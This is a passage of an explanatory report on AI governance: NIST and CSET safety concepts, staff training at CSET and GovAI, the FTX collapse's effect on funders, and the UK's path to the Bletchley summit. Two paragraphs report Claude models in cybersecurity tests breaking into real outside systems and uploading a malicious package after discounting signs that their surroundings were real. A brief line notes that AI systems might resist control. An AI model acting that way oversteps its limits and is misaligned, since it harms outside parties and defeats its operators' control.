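NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Congress had ordered it two years earlier, and companies could choose whether to follow it. The framework has much in common with CSET's explainers. NIST wanted AI systems to be safe, secure, interpretable and reliable, and it counted robustness as part of reliability. It named adversarial examples and data poisoning among the main security concerns. The framework had no separate heading for specification, and it covered privacy and fairness in far more depth than CSET's series. An official who had read the explainers would have found most of NIST's technical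 vocabulary familiar. NIST didn't necessarily take it from CSET, since both relied on the same research and NIST consulted hundreds of people. NIST later classified attacks on AI in more detail, under evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, and warned that no available defence was sure to work, according to Baker Botts' *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

CSET and NIST had both written mainly about systems built for a single task. In December 2021 Rudner and Toner wrote, correctly, that the vast majority of machine-learning systems performed "narrow, well-defined tasks", such as detecting credit card fraud. They added that until research improved, machine learning would be suited only to tightly limited settings. This was defensible advice, but eleven months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which would attempt almost any task a user typed. NIST had to publish a supplement on generative AI in 2024.

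The specification brief gave part of the explanation for why chatbots make false statements. A language model learns to predict the next word, which Rudner and Toner called a powerful but imperfect stand-in for giving a sensible answer. Readers in 2023 had to work out for themselves that a false sentence can be a very likely prediction, and they would have found almost nothing about users persuading a chatbot to break its rules.

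Officials in 2023 also wanted to know what a new model could help a malicious person do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* left this out because CSET had defined AI safety as the prevention of unintended behaviour. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) counts tests for dangerous capabilities among the field's established subjects, though it finds no agreement on the field's boundaries. CSET had carried out such a test in the GPT-3 study, which paired a new model with skilled operators and measured how well they could do something harmful. Governments later asked AI companies for something close to this. CSET presented the study as work on disinformation, not as a general method for examining new models.

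Arnold and Toner gave loss of control one sentence in *AI Accidents*, writing that a system might resist control, perhaps through a strategy it had learned in training. They illustrated it with a less dramatic case, in which an autopilot's stabilising feature works as designed but softens the pilots' commands until the plane crashes. Open Philanthropy had named accidents among the most important risks from advanced AI when it funded CSET, so the brief treatment probably didn't reflect a lack of interest. Arnold and Toner said they had chosen scenarios with technology that already existed or soon would, and in 2021 an official could more easily believe that an autopilot would cause a crash than that an AI system would resist control.

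Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 tested these categories. In each, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though without trying to hide what they were doing.

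All three of CSET's categories apply here. The models met conditions that their testers had not planned for, they pursued the assigned goal without the limits any sensible person would have assumed, and nobody stopped them in time. The division between accidents and attacks fits this case less well. In CSET's briefs, people attack AI systems or use them to attack others, and accidents happen in power stations and hospitals. Here the accident was a cyberattack that nobody intended. The Hewlett Foundation's 2019 grant for CyberAI listed accident risk in cyber operations as one of the project's first four topics, but CyberAI became better known for its work on hackers and propagandists.

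## Whom had these groups trained, and where were they by 2023?

By its own count, CSET employed 95 staff and 78 students in its first three years, and 19 of them had moved to jobs in public service by about early 2022. It said its two main goals were to produce research that influences policy and to prepare its staff for careers in policymaking. Open Philanthropy had listed training among the purposes of its 2019 grant to CSET.

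Of the 173 people CSET had employed, 19 (11 per cent) had entered public service. CSET still had 53 full-time staff, so at most about 120 people had left, and the 19 were roughly one in six of those. CSET did not say how many of the 19 worked on AI. The few who went to the White House in 2021 probably had more influence than all the others combined, because they worked on the chip export controls.

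### CSET's analysts and students

Most junior people joined CSET as research analysts or student assistants. According to CSET's job advertisement *Research Analysts*, analysts review technical literature, build datasets and explain their findings to non-experts. Officials who brief ministers on AI need much the same skills.

Tina Huang became an analyst in 2019 while studying for a master's degree at Georgetown. She wrote about immigration and the AI workforce, and CSET's congressional fellowship then placed her in the office of a member of Congress who was a leader on AI. She moved to Stanford's AI institute in 2021. Cindy Martinez had already advised senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security when she came to CSET for a semester, and she then went to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. CSET gave her a better grasp of the technology, but she would probably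 have worked in government anyway.

CSET was still taking on students in 2023, when it had 63 full-time staff and 37 Georgetown interns. More than half of the 41 people who joined that year were student assistants. Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown $246,564 in December 2021 and $239,061 in 2022 for a separate fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy.

### GovAI's fellows and scholars

GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship for people early in their careers. Fellows do a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field. Some of the 2022 fellows chose subjects entirely new to them, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022). Emma Bluemke, who managed GovAI's research, built the programme up from a group of four with very little structure.

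The fellowship took 12 people in 2022 and 24 in 2023, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). Between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024, GovAI also hosted 13 research scholars in one-year posts, which give them more time to build expertise. One scholar from the first group went on to lead a team at Demos, a British think tank. Another founded an organisation that arranges discussions between American and Chinese researchers.

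These numbers are small, and much of the growth came too late to meet the first rush of demand. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, GovAI had trained that year's 12 fellows and a few earlier ones. Its 24 fellows for 2023 were still in training while governments were looking for staff.

In early 2023 GovAI also tried out an eight-week course for people who worked in US policy or soon would. It covered AI, its risks and the policies that might reduce them, subjects many officials suddenly needed to learn. GovAI called the results encouraging but did not run the course again until 2025, when 16 people completed it.

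### How a university lends staff to the White House

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management, sets out the terms. The person must have held a career position at the home institution for at least 90 days. The loan can last two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. Afterwards the person can return to the old job or a similar one.

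The borrowed person can stay on the home institution's payroll. The agency and the institution negotiate how much of the cost the agency repays, which can be all, some or none. During the loan, federal conflict-of-interest law bars the person from working on a matter in which the home institution has a financial interest.

CSET had an advantage here because it belonged to a university. The act covers universities by name, while an independent think tank must first send an agency its founding documents and proof of non-profit status.

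In 2026 a newspaper used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of Ben Buchanan's loan from CSET to the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny used the personnel act to bring Buchanan in from CSET, where Buchanan directed the CyberAI project. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Although taxpayers therefore bore the cost, critics objected to his connection with CSET's donors. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

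Buchanan was a director for technology and national security on the National Security Council before he became the White House's special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) dates the adviser job from June 2023 to January 2025. He therefore started about four months before President Biden signed his main AI order, Executive Order 14110.

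Such loans are unusual. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined four agencies that seemed likely to use them often. Borrowed staff made up less than 1 per cent of those agencies' civilian workforce in each year from 2016 to 2020. The auditors also found that the government's personnel office had no complete count of these loans, so the number of AI specialists who arrived this way is unknown.

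### Where some of them were

Neither CSET nor GovAI published a full list of where its alumni worked in 2023. The table therefore includes some posts that the sources date to 2022 or 2024, and a scholar who worked with the British government while still at GovAI.

| Where | Person | Background | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Ben Buchanan | Director of CSET's CyberAI project | Special adviser for AI from June 2023 | Legal Tech News |
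| White House | Saif Khan | CSET researcher | On loan to the National Security Council, about early 2022 | CSET |
| Pentagon | Cindy Martinez | CSET semester analyst | Policy analyst at the AI centre, about early 2022 | CSET |
| RAND | Jason Matheny | CSET's founding director | President and chief executive from July 2022 | RAND |
| RAND | Lennart Heim | GovAI fellow, scholar and researcher | Head of a technical governance team by May 2024 | GovAI |
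| UK government | Ben Clifford | GovAI scholar | Worked with officials on the AI Safety Summit and AI Safety Institute | GovAI |
| Anthropic | Anne le Roux | GovAI's head of partnerships | Chief of staff to the president from early 2023 | GovAI |
| Google DeepMind | Allan Dafoe | GovAI's founder | Director of frontier safety and governance by May 2024 | GovAI |
| Stanford | Tina Huang | CSET analyst | Policy programme manager from mid-2021 | CSET |

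The people with the most senior posts had mostly established their reputations before CSET or GovAI existed. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency, and Buchanan had published a book on cybersecurity with Oxford University Press. CSET gave them a place to work on AI policy and colleagues to take with them into government, but it did not train them the way it trained Huang. Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI, later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

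### Lennart Heim

Heim is the best example of someone trained by one of these programmes. He joined GovAI's winter fellowship with little experience, stayed as a research scholar and then became a staff researcher. GovAI says that within two years he was a leading figure in the field and policymakers regularly sought his advice.

GovAI called him "an advertisement for our talent development efforts". It had an interest in saying so, but his output supports much of the claim. Between January 2023 and March 2024, GovAI listed at least 12 papers, official submissions and articles that he wrote or helped to write. They covered trends in AI hardware, the data centre industry and Chinese firms' evasion of chip controls.

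Much of this work concerned cloud computing, which lets customers rent chips instead of buying them. CSET's early reports had concentrated on who could make and buy chips. Heim and Janet Egan proposed that cloud companies verify who their largest customers are, as banks do. They also sent the Commerce Department a comment on what rented chips meant for export controls.

Heim then left GovAI for RAND, which Matheny ran, but kept an affiliation with GovAI. RAND gained someone who already knew the subject.

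### Helen Toner

Toner had worked in AI policy before CSET opened, first advising policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, then studying Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI. In September 2021, while at CSET, she joined the board of OpenAI, then a non-profit that controlled a company. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Toner had unusual access for a think tank researcher, but it gave her less information than one might expect. She said in 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release and learned of it on Twitter.

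In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, on how governments and AI companies can make their promises believable. *Decoding Intentions* proposed costly signals, meaning statements or actions that the sender would suffer for not honouring. One example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT was out. Anthropic gave up an early lead, which made its stated wish to avoid a race more credible. The paper contrasted this restraint with the rush that ChatGPT had set off among OpenAI's competitors.

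Altman complained that a board member's criticism could harm OpenAI while federal regulators were investigating it. On 17 November, Toner and three other directors dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, were leaving the board. Both were on GovAI's advisory board in 2024.

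The paper was probably not the main reason for Altman's dismissal. Toner later said that he had tried to use it to force her off the board, but that the directors had already lost trust in him because he withheld information. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI also found that trust had broken down, and concluded that the dismissal had not resulted from concerns about product safety. Toner had a formal power over a leading AI company that no government official had, but she could not keep the decision in place against the opposition of its staff and investors.

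### How much credit do the programmes deserve?

Almost all the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the programmes, and they naturally publicise their successes. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, an advertisement for the fellowship, lists governments, companies and universities where alumni have had influential jobs, but gives no numbers. Fellows told GovAI in surveys that the programme had been valuable, but this doesn't show that it changed their careers.

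GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the best figure, which is that about 60 per cent of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The others were mostly studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields. GovAI had no comparable figure in 2023, because it had only just built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers when it published this report.

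Even 60 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what the same people would have done otherwise. GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025 and took at most 81 fellows, fewer than one applicant in 200. People who pass such a selection are likely to do well whether or not they spend three months at GovAI. A fairer test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Heim's rapid rise from limited experience is better evidence that the training helped, but he is one person, and GovAI chose him as its example.

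AI companies also hired some of these people. Three core staff members left GovAI between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024, and two, le Roux and Bluemke, went to Anthropic. Some fellows joined Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while others went to the UK's AI Safety Institute, RAND and AI Now, a critic of the large technology firms. GovAI does not say how many went to each. It counts AI companies among the institutions it wants to help, so moves to them are successes by its own standard, but they left fewer candidates for a ministry trying to hire in 2023.

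### The same people and programmes in 2026

Training has since grown considerably. GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in London and Washington in 2026, four times as many as in 2023. Some time after April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used part of it for a training programme in technology policy.

Matheny still ran RAND in April 2026. Heim leads compute research there, according to his undated Just Security biography, *Lennart Heim*. Buchanan now teaches at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. Toner stayed at CSET after the OpenAI crisis, and CSET (2025) names her as its interim executive director.

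## What did the collapse of FTX do to AI governance groups?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the largest donors to work on existential risk that year. His money disappeared shortly before governments began seeking help with AI. CSET and GovAI do not appear to have taken any of it, but GovAI's legal host had taken millions, and several smaller groups had budgeted for it.

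### Nine months of the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried gave through the FTX Foundation, whose Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. The FTX Future Fund (2022) said at launch that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, about as much as CSET had for its first six or seven years, and that it could manage up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a small team that included Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism.

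The fund worked quickly. It gave the public three weeks to apply and received more than 1,700 applications. It gave over 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. By early summer it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 went to AI, totaling about $20 million.

Most of the AI grants went to technical researchers, students and prize competitions. The largest on *ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's public list, was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant out of language models. Policy groups received much less, and some of their grants were only partly about AI:

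| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Priorities Project | $1,180,000 in two grants | Legal research on long-term risks, including a year of salaries and running costs |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | A researcher and an assistant for three years, on skilled immigration and AI policy |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $820,000 | Work with the United Nations on preventing existential risks |
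| Rethink Priorities | $700,000 | Research on humanity's long-term prospects |
| CSIS | $75,000 | Events and podcasts on foreign talent and national security |
| Everett Smith | $35,000 | A policy retreat on governing AI |

The list omits the Center for AI Safety, which received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That is more than all the grants in the table combined.

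### Unpaid pledges and clawbacks

The fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but they gave no total.

Groups that had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, a court oversees its remaining assets for the benefit of its creditors. The managers of this estate can also try to recover some payments the company made before it failed, called a clawback, so that a company can't give its money away and leave its creditors with nothing. FTX had misused its customers' deposits, and those customers wanted them back.

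Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the two main kinds of claim in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which here means from about mid-August 2022. A fraudulent conveyance claim covers payments up to two years before the bankruptcy and alleges that the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach. It is harder to prove and usually targets large or irregular payments, but it can be made against a recipient who did nothing wrong.

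Suppose FTX had paid a think tank $300,000 in April 2022 and $200,000 in September, and had signed an agreement to pay another $100,000 in December. The estate could try to recover the September payment with a preference claim, but would need the harder kind of claim for the April one. The think tank could claim the unpaid $100,000, but it would have to wait with FTX's other unsecured creditors, and in November 2022 nobody knew whether they would get anything.

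Some recipients hoped to argue that they had given FTX something in return for the money. A reader of the counsel's post doubted that this would work for charities, because good research does not return money to the company. The counsel expected the process to take years. Until it ended, a careful director would hesitate to spend an FTX grant, even one already received.

### Which groups were exposed?

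CSET was in the safest position because it depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, and its latest large grant ran until 2024. Open Philanthropy announced in November 2022 that its funds had no exposure to FTX and that it would honour existing commitments. CSET could therefore plan for 2023 much as before.

GovAI had more donors. Ben Garfinkel, then its acting director, reported that it had raised $3.8 million in 2021 for the coming years, and thanked five sources, including Jaan Tallinn and an anonymous donor. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists the money GovAI had received by July 2022: nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. It lists nothing from FTX. About four-fifths of the listed money came from Open Philanthropy, so GovAI was more exposed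 to a change of policy there than to the loss of the Future Fund.

In 2023 GovAI drew on $4.2 million in donations and spent $3.9 million, mostly on staff. Its donors that year included the Waking Up Foundation and the Fickel Family Foundation. Its funds were modest, but they covered its researchers' pay through its busiest year up to then.

The Legal Priorities Project and the Simon Institute were more vulnerable. One of the Legal Priorities Project's two grants, for $700,000, was meant to cover a full year of salaries and operating expenses. The Future Fund's list shows what it had promised these groups, not what it had paid by November, so they may have lost less than the listed amounts.

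The Center for AI Safety had the most at stake of the groups concerned with AI risk. If the FTX estate had recovered the full $6.5 million, the center would have had to hand over more than the roughly $5.2 million Open Philanthropy gave it in November 2022, the month of the collapse. The timing of that grant suggests a rescue, though Open Philanthropy may have decided on it earlier. The money allowed the center to keep working in 2023, when it organised a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

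### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

Open Philanthropy was now by far the largest remaining donor in the field, but it had also become poorer, partly because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. In November it paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement. It made exceptions for urgent grants and for money that its main grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. It also opened an emergency application process for groups that had lost Future Fund money and looked for other large donors to help, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

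The pause lasted less than two months. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* explains how the organization then set a new standard for grants. Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX, by roughly how much good they expected from each dollar. They then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its money had to last 20 to 50 years, and decided how far down the ranking they could afford to fund.

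About 40 per cent of the money from those 18 months would have met the new standard outright, and another 30 per cent only under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. Open Philanthropy's best single estimate of the share that would have met it was 55 per cent. Staff had ranked parts of some large grants separately, because a group's second million dollars usually achieves less than its first. A group could therefore fall partly below the line and receive a smaller grant, so the estimate did not mean that Open Philanthropy would drop nearly half its grantees.

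Some readers of the November announcement thought Open Philanthropy should be spending more. They argued that the researchers and their projects were as good as before but suddenly short of money, so an extra dollar should achieve more than usual. Others replied that a grant from FTX did not prove that a project was good. Open Philanthropy was fairly cautious. It calculated that it could roughly double its spending before it was on course to run out of money within 20 years.

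Open Philanthropy still expected its total spending in these areas to stay level or rise, because it now had so many good applicants. The funding shortage was probably worst for new groups seeking a first grant in the winter of 2022–23. Established groups soon found money again. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

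### GovAI's legal host

When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, it arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism to act as its fiscal sponsor instead of becoming a charity itself. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations for a project and handles its legal and administrative affairs. By 2023 GovAI's sponsor was Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours.

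The Future Fund's public list includes $13.94 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the Effective Ventures projects it funded. After FTX failed, Effective Ventures' British charity reported the matter to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, which opened an inquiry in December 2022. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) reports that the regulator was concerned about two trustees who had connections with the FTX Foundation.

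GovAI therefore spent 2023 inside an organisation that was under investigation and faced a possible claim from the FTX estate. Donors to GovAI could reasonably have wondered whether their gifts would end up with FTX's creditors. Late that year, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that its two charities had settled with the estate for $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The settlement money had either come from FTX or been set aside for that purpose with the original donor's support, so new donations to projects such as GovAI would not go towards it.

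Effective Ventures hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages, and found no sign that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check the finding. The Charity Commission finished its own inquiry in May 2024 and found that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest.

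When Effective Ventures announced the settlement, it also said that all its projects would become independent, which it expected to take one to two years. It thought the events of 2022 had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many projects in one legal structure. GovAI planned to leave in 2024 and prepared to set up separate legal entities in Britain and the United States. It warned that the move would take significant staff time in a year when it expected demand for its advice to keep growing, but it hoped the change would make international work easier.

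### The damage to reputation

When the Future Fund's team resigned, Fortune (2022) recalled that Bankman-Fried had tried to brand himself as the world's "most generous billionaire". He had also been effective altruism's best-known example of someone who set out to get rich to give the money away. In comments on the team's resignation letter on the EA Forum, people who had left his trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2018 argued about how serious the early warning signs had been. One accused him of a "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards", while another thought accounts of the 2018 departures were exaggerated.

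FTX's connection with AI policy became prominent in Washington in October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial. Politico's article on Open Philanthropy's network described effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". The grants it described, to RAND, CSET and others, were funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The article named both CSET and Bankman-Fried, although CSET was not one of his known grantees.

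The association had some basis, because the two funders shared a philosophy and some people. Beckstead had moved from Open Philanthropy to the Future Fund, which had thanked colleagues at Open Philanthropy for their help. But the association made it easy to discredit a complicated network in a single phrase, regardless of what a particular think tank had published or who had paid for it. There is little sign that officials stopped asking for advice as a result. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified about AI to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, ten months after the bankruptcy.

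### How the claims ended

The estate tried to recover the largest donations first. *FTX Examiner Report*, a May 2024 post by a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, summarises what a court-appointed examiner learned about this effort. FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them, and had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. The $70 million probably includes Effective Ventures' settlement, which would be nearly two-fifths of it.

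Some people with grants under $50,000 still received letters demanding money. The post ended by urging readers to assume FTX's lawyers would see their comments.

The Center for AI Safety's case was still open in October 2023, when the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain information about the center's payments and contracts. The examiner's total does not show whether the center was among the non-profits that later paid.

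The FTX estate had until November 2024 to sue grantees. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate apparently did not extend the deadline. Any recipient it had not sued by then should be safe, unless the recipient had signed an agreement giving the estate more time. In October 2024, FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full (Fortune, 2024).

No AI policy group clearly closed because of the collapse. CSET grew during 2023, and GovAI had 25 people by May 2024. Smaller losses are harder to trace. Nearly half of the Future Fund's grants by the summer of 2022 were for less than $50,000, and many went to individuals for a few months of study or research. Think tanks' annual reports would not include someone who lost one of these grants and took a job in another field.

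## How did GovAI go from an Oxford research group to advising the UK government?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started a research group on the politics of AI at Yale in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, has called those systems "more or less toys". He has also described the group's founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world within decades, as speculative. GovAI grew out of this group and a later one at Oxford. It opened in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined the dangers of advanced AI at length.

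### Research before anyone asked for it

Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018. He sorted the subject into three clusters of questions:

- **The technical landscape:** what AI systems may become able to do, how soon, with what inputs (such as computing power and talent), and how hard it will be to make them safe.
- **AI politics:** how governments, companies, researchers and the public are likely to behave, for instance whether rivals in a race will skimp on safety.
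- **Ideal governance:** what rules and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate, and what values those should serve.

The agenda separated predictions about what people would do from arguments about what they should do. It had far more questions than recommendations, so an official who read it in 2018 could have done little with it, but it was more useful to young researchers looking for a topic. GovAI says it "helped define and shape the nascent field", which is plausible, since the centre's later work on computing power, company conduct and international agreements addresses many of the same questions.

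Some of the early research was about public opinion. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and found that 41 per cent supported the development of AI, 22 per cent opposed it, and 82 per cent thought that robots and AI needed careful management. That last statement is easy to agree with, but the result gave politicians some reason to think that voters would not object to oversight. In 2023 GovAI published preliminary results from a newer survey, which found that Americans and Europeans increasingly agreed on the need for careful management.

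In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, including Dafoe, Garfinkel and Jade Leung, proposed a more unusual idea, the windfall clause. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. The proposal's example was 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which was then about $850 billion a year, or roughly fifteen times Apple's profit. A company that thinks such profits unlikely would expect to give up very little by signing, and everybody else would get a claim on the money before anyone knew which company would earn it. But it might be hard to enforce the promise against a company that rich.

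None of this work was advice to British ministers on chatbots. When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, a staff member described most of its work so far as fairly foundational, and said it had done more research that might lead to concrete advice only in the previous year or two.

GovAI left Oxford because DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, offered Dafoe a senior job. The university would not let him hold both posts, and the centre's Oxford status depended on his appointment. GovAI decided to become an independent non-profit, which would also reduce administration and suit a network whose members mostly worked elsewhere.

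Dafoe was initially going to stay on as co-leader. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of one helped run it. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that no single sector (industry, government or academia) would have a majority on its board. It also took no money from private companies at the time. Garfinkel later took over as director. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, so GovAI would have had to find a new home anyway.

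### The warnings of 2021

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank founded by two former civil servants, began writing for ministers sooner than GovAI did. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a report on how the UK should prepare for extreme risks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it with the two founders. He now sits on GovAI's board.

*Future Proof* covered pandemics and other dangers as well as AI. On AI, it advised the government to track progress more closely, bring in more people with technical expertise, and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. A department could act on these recommendations, unlike most of GovAI's research agenda.

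Three months later the government published its National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". In it, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that does not do what people want. They promised to assess such risks and, as part of that, to look at how much technical expertise the government had.

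The timing and content suggest that *Future Proof* had some influence, but don't prove it. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had already talked about AI at the United Nations in 2019, when he asked whether it would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Officials could also have heard the same concerns directly from researchers in Oxford, Cambridge or DeepMind's London office.

The passage had little effect on policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy written at GovAI, describes the strategy as still mainly concerned with bias, lack of transparency and lost jobs. In July 2022 the government told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". It also wanted them to regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself.

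### From the white paper to Bletchley

The government kept to this approach in its white paper of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. According to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a GovAI event, existing regulators would apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields, at first with no legal duty to do so. Ministers acknowledged that large general-purpose models might not fit this scheme but thought it "premature" to regulate them.

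The government also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. At first, its aims were mostly economic, to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage businesses to adopt the technology, though ministers also mentioned safety.

Within three months the emphasis had changed. In May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the official statement, quoted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He also put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, in charge of the taskforce and shifted its focus to safety. In March Hogarth had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

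Hogarth's main problem was staffing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the taskforce, employed about 1,500 civil servants, but Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that only one was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join the department in April. The 2021 promise to look at the government's technical expertise had evidently not led to much hiring.

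Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure is generous, because one professor can add more years than several good recruits in their twenties, but the team did grow, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

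The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, as did the European Union. A smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies to work together on safety tests. The participants also commissioned an international scientific report on AI risk, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, and planned more summits in South Korea and France.

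Sunak meanwhile made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, the first such body in any government. It tests new models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one moved as fast as a start-up. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so Clark was well informed about its work but also had a stake in it.

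The government did not change its position on legislation. In August, a House of Commons committee had asked for a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws. Sunak answered in a speech a week before the summit that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but that the UK would "not rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet understand (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). The King's Speech contained only a minor reference to AI. Over the year, the government had become much more worried about advanced AI and much better at examining it, but it had not placed any new legal duties on companies.

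### What GovAI supplied

GovAI called 2023 "the moment we had spent years preparing for". It says it wrote several memos for British policymakers, lent staff to the science department, and spoke at the summit. Garfinkel and Lennart Heim also published a blog post on what the summit should aim to achieve. The taskforce's two 2023 progress reports do not confirm the memos or the staff loans, and they came out too early to cover GovAI's remarks at the summit.

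| Contribution | GovAI's account | Government record |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice | Several memos in 2023 | None in the taskforce's two reports |
| Loans of staff | Secondments to the science department | The taskforce names two secondees, both from the Collective Intelligence Project |
| Formal partnership | None claimed | The taskforce lists 11 partners, not including GovAI |
| Conference on company safety frameworks, November 2024 | Joint organiser with the institute | The institute's own page, which Ritchie and colleagues cite |

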